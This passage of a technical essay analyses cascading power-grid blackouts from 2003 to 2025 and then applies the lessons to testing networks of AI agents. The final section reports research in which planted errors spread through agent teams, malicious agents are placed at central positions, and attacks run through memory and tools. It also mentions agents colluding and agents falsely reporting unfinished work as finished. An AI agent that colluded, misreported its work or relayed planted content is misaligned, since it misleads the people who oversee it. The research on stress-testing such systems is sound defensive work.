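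The heavy tail makes this harder. Chen and colleagues cite exponents between −1 and −2 for the distribution of North American blackout sizes, which makes blackouts of 2,000 to 4,000 MW at least half as common as those of 1,000 to 2,000 MW. Since the larger blackouts are twice the size, they account for at least as much lost demand in total. The expected loss therefore depends heavily on rare events that a modest sample may not contain. Dai and colleagues found that their estimate settled after 1,000 double outages on the 200-bus grid but was still rising after 2,000 on a 2,000-bus grid.

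Common-cause outages are difficult for both methods. In a worst-case search, a planner has to list the shared cause as one event. TRELSS, a cascade simulator run on a 16,000-bus western model with about 33,000 initiating events, handles a related problem by removing predetermined groups of components together when a fault occurs. Random sampling has to represent the shared cause as a correlation between the first outages. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) adds weather and clusters of nearby initial outages to OPA. This improved the match with recorded cascades, though any model is easier to fit with more adjustable parameters.

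The two methods suit different decisions. A utility choosing which lines to inspect can use a list of dangerous sets without knowing their probabilities, but a regulator deciding how much to spend needs the probabilities too. Later work on Random Chemistry combines the two methods, using the dangerous sets it finds to estimate risk. Neither method helps if the simulator lacks the mechanism that spreads the failure.

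### Overvoltage relays and learned models

Leaving one type of relay out of a simulator can hide a cascade. Many power plants absorb reactive power, which holds the voltage down. If a relay disconnects one of these plants because the voltage is too high, the absorption stops and the voltage rises at other plants. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a study prompted by that year's blackout in Spain and Portugal, simulated this on three test grids. With overvoltage relays in the model, 11, 4 and 17 plants tripped. Without them, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the voltage at which a relay would have acted, and there was no cascade.

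Such cascades happen too fast for operators to respond. In the 108 events simulated in *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026), plants tripped 1,363 times without intervention. Automatic changes to the plants' reactive power prevented all of these trips when the relays waited at least 160 milliseconds before tripping. In one case, the voltage recovered 28 milliseconds before the relay's timer ran out. When the relays waited only 50 milliseconds, in some events no correction was fast enough.

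Other researchers want to use utilities' actual relay settings. *Causal Discovery for Resiliency-Prioritized Transmission Expansion Planning in Power Systems* (2026) proposes comparing each simulated disturbance with the settings in the regional operator's data, including settings for impedance relays and generator protection. If a relay would act, the program updates the simulated grid to reflect that action and repeats the analysis. This could predict the action of a relay like the one at Bina if the recorded setting is right and the program starts from the true flows and voltages.

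Learned models are faster but less detailed. An influence graph uses many earlier cascades to estimate how likely each outage is to lead to each of the others. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) combines such a graph with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action to take as a simulated cascade develops. Guo, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph*, use a related graph to find the lines most involved in severe cascades. A graph trained on simulated cascades omits whatever the simulator omits, including the effects of Zone 3 relays if the simulator doesn't model them.

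### Mechanisms from 2003, 2006 and 2012

Simulators now cover most of the electrical mechanisms in the three blackouts, though seldom all in one program.

| Mechanism | Blackout | Coverage in simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded lines trip one after another | 2003, 2006, 2012 | Standard |
| Zone 3 relays trip on heavy load at low voltage | 2003, 2012 | Missing from COSMIC; possible with recorded settings |
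| Generators lose synchronism | 2003, 2006, 2012 | Dynamic simulators only |
| Small generators disconnect at abnormal frequency | 2006 | Some dynamic simulators |
| One cause removes several lines | 2003 | Weather in OPA; trees only if a planner adds them |
| Relays fail to disconnect customers | 2012 | Simulators include the relays but normally assume they work |
| Alarms stall, or operators misjudge or ignore a danger | 2003, 2006, 2012 | Missing |

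In a 2008 review for an IEEE task force, Baldick, Chowdhury and colleagues count operators' mistakes among the hidden links that only an event exposes. But most simulators either leave operators out or assume they are competent. Even the slowest simulated operator that Chen and colleagues tested adjusts the whole grid after every fourth trip and always disconnects as little demand as possible.

Fitzmaurice and colleagues stop a simulated cascade if no line fails for 30 minutes, assuming that operators will have dealt with it by then. This rule ended about 62 percent of the triple-outage cascades they compared. In Ohio, 26 minutes passed between the first and second large line outages. If the second line had lasted five minutes longer, a simulation with this rule would have stopped before it failed, even though the operators did not know anything was wrong.

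A simulator could treat a stalled alarm system like a jammed relay, as a failure that has a small chance of occurring and delays every response. A realistic probability is hard to find. American transmission outage records include human error as a cause of outages, but that category would not cover an operator who fails to notice an outage, because the operator did not cause it.

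## Rule changes and the blackouts that followed, up to 2026

After the blackouts of 2003, 2006 and 2012, investigators asked for better enforcement, data and coordination far more often than for searches of more outage combinations. Some of the rules that followed took more than a decade to become binding. Later blackouts show which gaps those rules closed and whether a wider search could have covered the remaining ones.

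### What the investigators asked for

The Task Force made 46 recommendations after the 2003 blackout, and UCTE made five after the European split of 2006. They are grouped below by main subject.

| Main subject | Task Force | UCTE |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement, regulation and institutions | 17 | 1 |
| Visibility, software and data | 5 | 1 |
| Coordination, procedures and training | 5 | 2 |
| Relays and automatic load shedding | 1 | 0 |
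| Tree clearance | 1 | 0 |
| Voltage and reactive power | 1 | 0 |
| Wider outage studies | 0 | 1 |
| Corrections at the companies involved | 1 | 0 |
| Physical and cyber security, nuclear plants | 15 | 0 |

The number of recommendations on a topic is a poor guide to its importance, since one recommendation on relays and one on trees led to two of the most consequential American standards. UCTE recommended that operators simulate outages in their neighbours' grids, which widens the area a search covers without increasing the number of outages it combines.

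India's Enquiry Committee recommended an audit of relay settings, coordinated planning of line outages, and transfer limits that operators recalculate after a forced outage. It also recommended stronger penalties for disobeying the control centres and more equipment to absorb reactive power, so that operators would not have to open lines to hold the voltage down. None of the three investigations made a search for worst-case combinations a main recommendation. That was reasonable for Germany and India, because a single outage was enough to start the cascade from the grid's actual state.

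### The rules that followed

In 2005 the US Congress gave the federal government the power to make reliability standards binding, and the first ones took effect in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A later standard on load encroachment requires, in its basic form, that a line relay not trip at 150 percent of the line's rated current when voltage has fallen to 85 percent of normal. Under those conditions, the apparent impedance is 0.85/1.5, or 57 percent, of its value at rated current and full voltage. The Sammis-Star relay tripped in 2003 at about 76 percent of that value, so a relay that met the standard would probably not have tripped.

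The vegetation standard requires owners of large lines to inspect them every year and keep trees a minimum distance from the wires at any load within the line's rating. A line that can touch a tree at 44 percent of its rating violates the standard, so the ratings in the screening model are now more trustworthy. The requirement to assess the grid every 30 minutes came later, after another blackout in 2011.

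Europe had no binding regulation covering outages in neighbouring grids until 2017. A supporting methodology from ACER, the EU agency for cooperation among energy regulators, sets out how operators decide which foreign equipment to observe and which foreign outages to simulate, and how they treat exceptional contingencies that could affect other countries. In 2006, RWE simulated only outages in its own grid and on its cross-border lines. It would now also have to simulate the loss of a neighbour's line if that loss had a large enough effect on RWE's flows.

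In 2013, India added the test POSOCO had asked for to its planning rules, in which a second outage occurs after operators have adjusted to the first. The rules allow planners to disconnect some customers in that case. Regional committees coordinate outages in advance. The grid code of 2023 requires owners of large substations to audit their relays every year and to bring in outside auditors every five years.

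### Arizona and California, 2011

On 8 September 2011 about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and north-western Mexico lost power within 11 minutes. The joint inquiry by FERC and NERC found that the cascade began when a single 500-kilovolt line in Arizona tripped while a technician was switching equipment at a substation. American standards had been binding for four years, and under them no single outage should have caused a cascade.

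Power bound for San Diego shifted onto the smaller grid of the Imperial Irrigation District, in the desert to the east. In less than 40 seconds, overload relays disconnected two transformers there. The district had set the relays to trip at 127 percent of the transformers' normal rating. The relay standard would have required a higher setting, but it did not cover these transformers because their lower-voltage side ran at only 92 kilovolts. Neighbouring operators mostly left equipment below 100 kilovolts out of their studies, so their models did not include the route by which the failure spread, and searching over more outages in those models would not have found it.

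Before the first trip, the district's screening program showed that losing one of the two transformers would overload the other enough to trip it, but the operator on duty was not watching the results. The inquiry concluded that the operators had not been running the grid in a secure N-1 state.

### A busbar coupler in Croatia, 2021

Continental Europe's grid split again on 8 January 2021, this time into two parts. ENTSO-E, the association of transmission operators that succeeded UCTE, reported in *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021) that the first event was the trip of a 400-kilovolt busbar coupler at Ernestinovo, Croatia, on excessive current. The coupler was carrying a large flow from the Balkans towards western Europe. When it opened, that power shifted to other lines, and a line in Serbia tripped less than half a minute later. The north-western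 part was suddenly short of about 6,000 MW. Automatic systems cut supply to large industrial customers in France and Italy that had agreed to such interruptions, and operators rejoined the two parts after about an hour.

The coupler was apparently not on the Croatian operator's contingency list. Such lists usually consist of lines, transformers and generators, and ENTSO-E afterwards recommended that operators consider couplers in their security calculations. If the coupler was not listed, the trigger was a single outage that the program never tested, and a search over any number of lines would also have missed it. Power stations in the region were following their schedules closely, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021*, so a bad forecast of generation does not explain the failure. The rest of the cascade began with ordinary overloads, which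 a standard model includes. Operators could not have acted after the coupler tripped, but they could have reduced the flow through it beforehand if contingency screening had shown the need.

### Two lines in the Balkans, 2024

The blackout of 21 June 2024 is the strongest argument for an N-2 search since the Ohio blackout. It cut off much of Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina and coastal Croatia. According to CGES's *ENTSO-e publishes final report on the June 21. 2024. Incident* (2025), a summary by Montenegro's transmission operator, two 400-kilovolt lines failed 13 minutes apart, one within Montenegro and one between Albania and Greece. The summary lists these faults first among seven direct causes. Voltage then collapsed across the region. Balkan Green Energy News' *Overgrown vegetation caused Balkans blackout on June 21* (2024) reports that investigators found overgrown vegetation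 under both lines.

An N-2 search could have found this pair if its model had covered all the countries involved and calculated voltage. The fast method of Turitsyn and Kaplunovich finds every pair that overloads a line, but it could have missed this pair because it does not calculate voltage. As in Ohio, a planner who multiplied the two lines' separate outage rates would have dismissed the pair as too unlikely, but heat and neglected trees made both lines more likely to fail on the same afternoon.

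Ordinary single-outage screening might also have caught the danger, because once the first line was out, only one more outage was needed to lose the second. But the 13 minutes between the two outages was less than the 15 minutes that the European regulation allows between assessments, and even an operator who saw the danger at once would have had to find a remedy and carry it out. A warning from a search the day before would have been much more useful, because the cheapest remedy was to cut the trees.

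### Chile, February 2025

On 25 February 2025 almost all of Chile lost power after both circuits of a 500-kilovolt line north of Santiago tripped together. The circuits were carrying about 1,800 MW from northern solar plants towards the capital. Chile's grid coordinator traced the trip to the line's protection and communication equipment; there was no fault on the line itself.

Any N-2 search tests this event, as does a contingency list that treats the double-circuit line as a single outage, but a screening program that removes one circuit at a time misses it. The two circuits shared a corridor and a protection scheme, so losing both was far more likely than two independent failures. Simulating the consequences was harder than identifying the outage, because the grid split and the southern part depended on automatic load shedding, which failed to save it. Operators had no time to intervene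 after the trip. They could only have prepared by limiting the flow to an amount the south could lose without collapsing, which would have wasted cheap solar power on ordinary days.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off electricity to more than 50 million people, and parts of Spain were without power for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. An Expert Panel of 49 members from grid operators and regulators published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by overvoltage.

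In Spain, as in India, reactive power from lightly loaded lines pushed the voltage up unless something absorbed it. Large conventional power stations were supposed to adjust their absorption to the voltage. Operators could also switch on shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but only by hand. Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for each megawatt it produces. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 megavars less, and the voltage rises.

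Two oscillations occurred in the half hour before the blackout. From 12:03 to 12:08 p.m., power and voltage in Spain and Portugal swung 0.63 times a second, which the panel traced to power electronics in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22 p.m., a slower swing of about 0.2 cycles a second involved the whole continental grid. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure by connecting more lines, reducing Spain's exports and changing the control mode of the direct-current link to France. The oscillations died down.

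The same measures raised the voltage. Each extra line added reactive power, and the lines consumed less of it at lower flows. Operators had also switched off some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 p.m., about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected and the voltage was still within limits, but it then began to climb.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect, a further 208 MW |
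| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so this one trip removed more absorption than the 500 MW reduction before it. Voltage rose at other plants, their relays tripped, and each trip removed further absorption. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected on high voltage, which increased demand on the grid by the amount they had been producing.

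As generation disappeared, the frequency fell and relays automatically disconnected customers. This load shedding had a drawback, because reducing the load on the lines tends to raise the voltage. The panel found that the load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. In its simulations, Spain would have fallen out of step with France even with much higher inertia (the stored energy of heavy spinning generators). UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) stresses this result in response to commentators who blamed a lack of inertia. More reactive reserve could have prevented the cascade.

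### A grid that passed its checks

The Iberian grid was N-1 secure by the official definition. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a summary of the panel's earlier factual report, says that the regional coordination centres had found no violation of the criterion in their planning for the day of the blackout. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and another replaced it overnight. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) recounts that the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, ran new security assessments that morning and concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Red Eléctrica (2026) emphasises that every analysis showed a grid meeting all security criteria, and that the panel did not list its scheduling of generation among the causes. The company has an obvious interest in making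 both points, but the coordination centres' results support the first.

Under a Spanish rule dating from 1998, the 400-kilovolt grid could run at up to 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The grid could therefore meet the criterion in a simulated outage by staying within its limits, even at a voltage where some plants were free to disconnect.

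Many plants tripped even sooner. When the Granada transformer tripped, its 400-kilovolt side was at 417.9 kilovolts, below the stricter Portuguese limit. The relay measured voltage on the 220-kilovolt side, which was relatively higher because of the transformer's fixed setting. It tripped without delay. At Badajoz, the last readings before the trip ranged from 429.9 to 434.0 kilovolts, still under 435. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, at least ten of the trips did not comply with the applicable requirements.

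The warning signs did not qualify as incidents on Europe's classification scale. The scale counts a high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, and in Spain the voltage stayed more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds. None of the earlier oscillations met any of the scale's criteria, according to an excerpt from the panel's report reprinted in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

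### Would any search have found it?

In its first account of the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that the accumulated events had gone far beyond the N-1 criterion. This is correct if every trip is counted, but most of the trips were part of the cascade, as with the three lines in POSOCO's "N-G-3". An N-k search would have had to find what came before the cascade.

The preceding events were hardly outages. Operators had connected lines, reduced exports and switched off reactors, and hundreds of plants had then lowered their output, mostly for ordinary reasons such as a change of schedule. A search that removes components includes none of these changes. It could have included the Granada transformer as a single outage, but a standard model would have shown only a modest rise in voltage and no violation.

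According to *The Iberian Blackout*, which draws on the final report, the voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts in about a minute, but even the investigators' static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kilovolts of that rise. A program that underestimates the rise by three-quarters will classify almost any combination of outages as safe. The base case was also incomplete, because operators could not see solar systems below 1 MW or the voltages inside many plants. Nobody checked in real time whether conventional power stations were absorbing as much reactive power as the rules required. Several met the required value less than 75 percent of the time and faced no financial consequence.

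*The Iberian Blackout* also describes a screening program for this kind of failure. Its list of events includes ramps and switching as well as outages. For each event, the program estimates the voltage at every plant's relay over the next second or two, allows for the relay's delay, and predicts which plants will trip. The researchers tested it on an artificial 2,000-bus grid with 26 renewable plants. When the plants reduced their output by 708 MW over 48 seconds, the first one tripped after 15 seconds, and four seconds later the area had separated from the rest of the grid. No plants tripped when they controlled their voltage instead of holding a fixed power factor.

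Before that reduction, the program screened 74 possible events in less than four minutes. In full simulations, 33 of them tripped at least one more plant. The program flagged all 33, plus 11 harmless ones. Twenty of the 33 were the loss of a single plant, so on this grid a search of single outages would have been enough if it had modeled the relays.

The result shows that such a screen can work, but it is weaker evidence that one would have worked in Spain. In an earlier version of the grid, closer to the original data, 57 simulations produced no collapse. The researchers made several changes to produce one, including adding surplus reactive power, weakening the connection to the neighbouring area and taking some conventional generators offline. They based many of these changes on conditions in the panel's report, but they chose them knowing the outcome.

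The screen also needs data that operators often lack. On four other test grids, it could guarantee that 110 of 185 events were harmless when it had measurements from inside the plants. With measurements from the transmission grid alone, it had too little information about 98 percent of the plants and could not guarantee that any of the events were harmless. Spanish operators were probably closer to having only grid measurements, since even the panel struggled to obtain plant data months later.

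The panel found manual voltage control too slow to act on a warning in the last 38 seconds. The ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the rise in voltage were a better opportunity, because an operator who knew how close the relays were to tripping could have switched reactors back on without disconnecting any customers. The most effective remedies were older, more routine measures, namely correct relay settings and renewable plants that control voltage.

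Sources disagree about whether anyone should have foreseen the blackout. ENTSO-E and Red Eléctrica describe it as unprecedented. *The Iberian Blackout* grants that the exact sequence was hard to predict but argues that the weaknesses behind it were visible and neglected. The paper's view seems better supported. The rules specified the narrow voltage margin, and the operator's own records showed the poor performance of the conventional plants, even if nobody had connected these two facts with the relay settings.

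The panel's 21 recommendations range from voltage control and oscillations to sharing data and restoring supply. They include switching reactors automatically, applying the European limit of 420 kilovolts to Spain, checking relay settings, and making defence plans respond to high voltage. Two amend recommendations from the report on the 2024 Balkan blackout, which had already recommended indicators of a weakened grid and more reactive support. None of the 21 is binding, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone carries them out.

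### North Macedonia, three weeks later

A smaller blackout on 18 May 2025 had much the same cause. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025*, published in April 2026, describes how high voltage on a quiet spring night disconnected every transformer between the country's 400-kilovolt grid and the 110-kilovolt grid that supplies its customers. The country lost its entire load, about 485 MW, at 4:59 a.m., while the 400-kilovolt grid stayed live.

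The regional centres' screening for 18 May predicted that all the 400-kilovolt nodes in North Macedonia would exceed their voltage limit. It still classed the grid as N-1 secure, because that classification covered only power flows. MEPSO, the national operator, had not delivered a model for 18 May, so the centre used the one from 13 May as the base case.

There was also time to act, because the first two transformers tripped at 2:26 a.m., two and a half hours before the blackout. MEPSO reconnected both within half an hour, but they tripped again. It never contacted the regional centre. MEPSO had known for years about high voltage on spring and autumn nights, and had already adjusted transformer relays and taken one line out of service to contain it. During the restoration, opening two lines that were bringing in reactive power from neighbouring countries finally lowered the voltage. An operator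 could have simulated that step hours earlier, though opening the lines would have weakened the grid in other ways.

No search over combinations was necessary here, since the forecast showed the danger with every component in service.

### The cases that never became blackouts

A sceptic can object that official investigations examine only the cases that screening missed. If screening prevented 99 blackouts for every one it let through (an invented figure), the investigators' reports would look the same as if it prevented none.

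The objection is sound, because the reports leave out the many outages that do not lead to blackouts. North American utilities report several thousand automatic outages of high-voltage lines to NERC every year, and very few spread. Hanna-Juniper, one of the three lines lost near Cleveland in 2003, had six sustained outages in 2001 without causing a blackout.

The changes that operators make because of a simulation are better evidence that screening works than outages that end harmlessly, since a grid with plenty of spare capacity would survive most outages anyway. German transmission operators order power stations to raise or lower their output when calculations show that a line would be overloaded, often only after a further outage. In 2024 these and related measures totalled roughly 30 terawatt-hours and cost nearly 3 billion euros, according to the German regulator. Most of these orders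 probably avert nothing worse than one overloaded line, but if operators ignored all the warnings, the grid would be running outside the N-1 criterion for much of the year.

The bias matters less when judging what a wider search would add. An N-k search can only improve on ordinary screening where that screening passed the grid or never ran, and investigators study those cases. Among them, the Balkan and Chilean blackouts began with the loss of pairs of lines that an N-2 search could have included. The Arizona line and the Croatian coupler were single outages missing from a model or a list of outages to check. Voltage and relays were decisive in Spain and North Macedonia.

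Six cases are too few for percentages, and they leave out the days when a grid passed its checks but was one or two outages from collapse and escaped by luck. The Croatian separation is close to such a case, since most customers noticed nothing. A record that included those days might have a larger share of dangerous pairs and a smaller share of single outages, because pairs take two failures to reveal and so come to light later.

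The Iberian panel proposed collecting some of these cases by having operators examine every unexpected generator trip during normal operation, so that they find wrong relay settings before those settings contribute to a blackout. This depends on plants keeping records. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) notes that the panel could not establish why some generators had tripped before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings.

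## What the blackouts suggest for testing networks of AI agents

Groups of AI agents can fail in some of the ways that power grids do. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, for instance by running code or editing a file. An agent ecosystem is a group of many agents that exchange messages and act on shared systems. The agents may all serve one company or many people who want different things.

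Agents that pass tests alone may still fail together. Anderson argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that safety properties often do not carry over from single agents to groups. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that groups of agents showed conformity and something like collusion without being told to, and that safeguards on the individual agents were not enough to prevent it.

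### What could fail in a team of 1,000

In November 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described an experiment in which 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) explains that one agent led the team and 999 helped. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. But they all ran the same early version of Claude Fable 5.2, and all their requests passed through one gateway, which connected them to the model, a code repository and a database where they claimed tasks and shared notes.

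An N-k search over this team could choose a helper that reports unfinished work as finished, a false note in the database or a tool that stops responding. It could also choose the gateway, the database or the lead, on which every other agent depends. The computer check limits one kind of error, because it rejects a wrong proof no matter which agent wrote it, but few other tasks have such a strict check. Even with the check, a false note could send hundreds of agents to work on the wrong thing.

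A cascade can spread through a network of AI agents when agents rely on a false statement and repeat it to others, or when they exhaust a shared resource, so that other agents' work fails too. Anthropic had the second problem when about 100 agents shared one machine. More than half of those runs exhausted memory, disk space or processor time, and the researchers had to stop or restart them.

As with grids, a test needs a threshold that separates a cascade from a local fault. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call it "false consensus" when the share of agents relying on an error stays above a set level for several rounds.

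### How one error reaches every agent

Xie and colleagues measured how an error spreads through teams of AI agents built with six widely used frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with agents assigned to review the others' work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) had described the same pattern, in which an agent accepts a flawed result as a valid premise where a human colleague might have questioned it.

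Xie and colleagues model the spread with a formula for sᵢ(t), the probability that agent i relies on the error in round t:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here β is the chance that a message from an agent that relies on the error passes it on, and δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the error later drops it. The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The best fit for teams in which all agents read each other's messages was β = 0.37. An agent then has a 37 percent chance of adopting the error if one other agent relies on it. If three others do, the chance rises to 1 − 0.63³, or 75 percent, even if all three took the error from the same source.

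The formula also gives a condition for early growth, βρ(A) > δ, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue in absolute value) of the matrix that records which agent reads which. This condition does little to separate safe teams from unsafe ones. In the fitted teams, β was at least 0.37 and δ at most 0.025. Since ρ(A) is at least 1 wherever messages can travel in a loop, any team with a loop and similar values meets the condition. In a strict one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no growth, yet an error can still pass from each agent to the next. Xie and colleagues call the measure a heuristic and do not offer it as a guarantee for deployment.

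How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central manager, an error that started with the manager reached every agent. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9 percent in one framework and 9.7 percent in the other. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that malicious agents also had more effect in the central position. It also found that a single attacker was generally less successful in a group of eight than in a group of four, because the additional sound agents diluted its influence. A larger team can therefore be safer when only one agent is at fault.

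That advantage is much weaker when the same error reaches many agents at once. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six team structures with three Qwen language models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. They gave an error either to one agent or to every agent that received the shared input. Averaged over the six structures, an error at one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, while the shared error lowered it by 16 to 27. In one team using the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the shared error cut accuracy from 38 to 8 percent.

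Part of this gap exists because more agents received the error. But in practice a common cause also introduces errors into several agents at once, so a test that plants errors in one agent at a time would underestimate the damage several times over.

Removing the agent that started the trouble may not be enough. *INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes attackers from the agents they infect, which then pass the harmful content on. When the defence left infected agents in place, attacks through memory succeeded 11 percent more often, and attacks through tools 30 percent more often, than when it covered both groups. According to the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a system is also much harder to return to a clean state once an error is in shared memory.

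### Searches for the most damaging starting point

Some researchers already search for the place where a fault would do the most harm. In Xie and colleagues' model, that place is the agent with the largest entry in the matrix's leading eigenvector. In a centrally managed team, this agent is the manager. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) compares placing malicious agents at the best-connected positions with placing them at random. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) scores the routes from an entry point to a target and selects the one with the strongest total influence.

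Ranking positions or routes is much faster than testing combinations, but it does not produce minimal trigger sets. It could also overlook agents that matter only in combination. Eppstein and Hines found that a search of the Polish grid that left out lightly loaded lines would miss about half of the dangerous triples. Agents that send few messages might matter in the same way, and a ranking by connections would put them last.

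Yu and colleagues developed a method that resembles the use of outage factors in grid screening. They measure how much each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, then calculate the effect on the final answer without running the whole team again. In simplified form, the method multiplies the factors along each route and adds the results. Suppose agent A passes 80 percent of an error to both B and C, each of them passes half of what it receives to D, and D absorbs 60 percent of the error from each. The effect on D is 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.48. Without C, it would be 0.24. The full method uses matrices because it tracks four kinds of error.

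The method ranked the cases well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 between the predicted and measured order. The best of three simpler methods, which ignored the team's structure, reached 0.36 to 0.58. The full method was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. Testers could therefore use its ranking to choose which cases to run in full, much as grid operators use the linear power flow. One weakness is that a language model scored the errors, and Yu and colleagues checked its reliability, but not for the scores behind these correlations.

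### One thousand agents and one shared flaw

A large team of agents, like a large grid, has too many possible combinations of failures to test them all. Suppose each of 1,000 agents can fail in ten ways, such as giving a wrong answer, falsely reporting success or repeating a request endlessly, and each test takes a minute. Testing every pair of failures in two different agents, one pair at a time, would take about 95 years.

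| Agents at fault | Sets of agents | Tests with ten failure modes | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 7 days |
| 2 | 499,500 | about 50 million | 95 years |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | about 166 billion | about 316,000 years |

A minute is optimistic for a team whose actual task took more than a day. One test per case is also too few, because agents can respond differently to identical conditions. If a set of faults causes a cascade in one run out of ten, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

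Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and that model has a flaw. This is a single event, but a search that treats the agents as independent counts it as 1,000 separate failures (k = 1,000). If the flaw makes every agent fail in the same way, there are only ten cases to test, one for each failure mode, and testing them takes ten minutes. A search that starts with single agents and works up to pairs and triples would never reach these cases.

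Assuming that agents behave independently can also greatly understate the chance of a joint failure. Suppose that 1,000 agents share a database, that it fails if 50 or more of them flood it with requests on the same day, and that each agent does so on 1 day in 100. If the agents are independent, about ten of them flood the database on a typical day, and the chance of 50 or more is less than 1 in 10^19. If instead an unusual input appears on 1 day in 100 and makes all of them flood the database, it fails about once every 100 days. Tests of single agents would show the same rate of 1 in 100 in both cases.

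Searching for minimal trigger sets would be a poor way to describe this failure. It takes at least 50 of the 1,000 agents to bring down the database, and any 50 will do, so there are about 10^85 minimal trigger sets. An algorithm that starts with many faults and removes the unnecessary ones would quickly find one of these sets, but a list of 50 agents would not identify the model they share as the cause.

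Experiments have produced behaviour close to this example. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model started a software project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity quickly wrote programs that polled it 30 times a second. In one run, agents made 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117. The queue could fail without any agent malfunctioning. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude.

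Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If three models have errors of equal variance and a correlation of 0.78, averaging their forecasts lowers the error variance by 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent.

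How much of this agreement is surprising depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more often than they would by chance just because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. This is a good objection to the idea that the models are unusually alike, but it matters less for testing a group, because a question that is hard for every model is itself a common cause of failure.

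### A cloud failure without a broken component

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud services in northern Virginia were disrupted for about 14 and a half hours. The programs involved were ordinary automation, but like AI agents, they acted on shared systems without waiting for people. Amazon's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the start to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on.

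A program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for distributing traffic among servers. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently so that the system can keep working if one copy fails.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then met unusually long delays.

2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.

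3. The slow Enactor did not repeat its check, and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.

4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This left the database without any address, in a state that no Enactor could repair.

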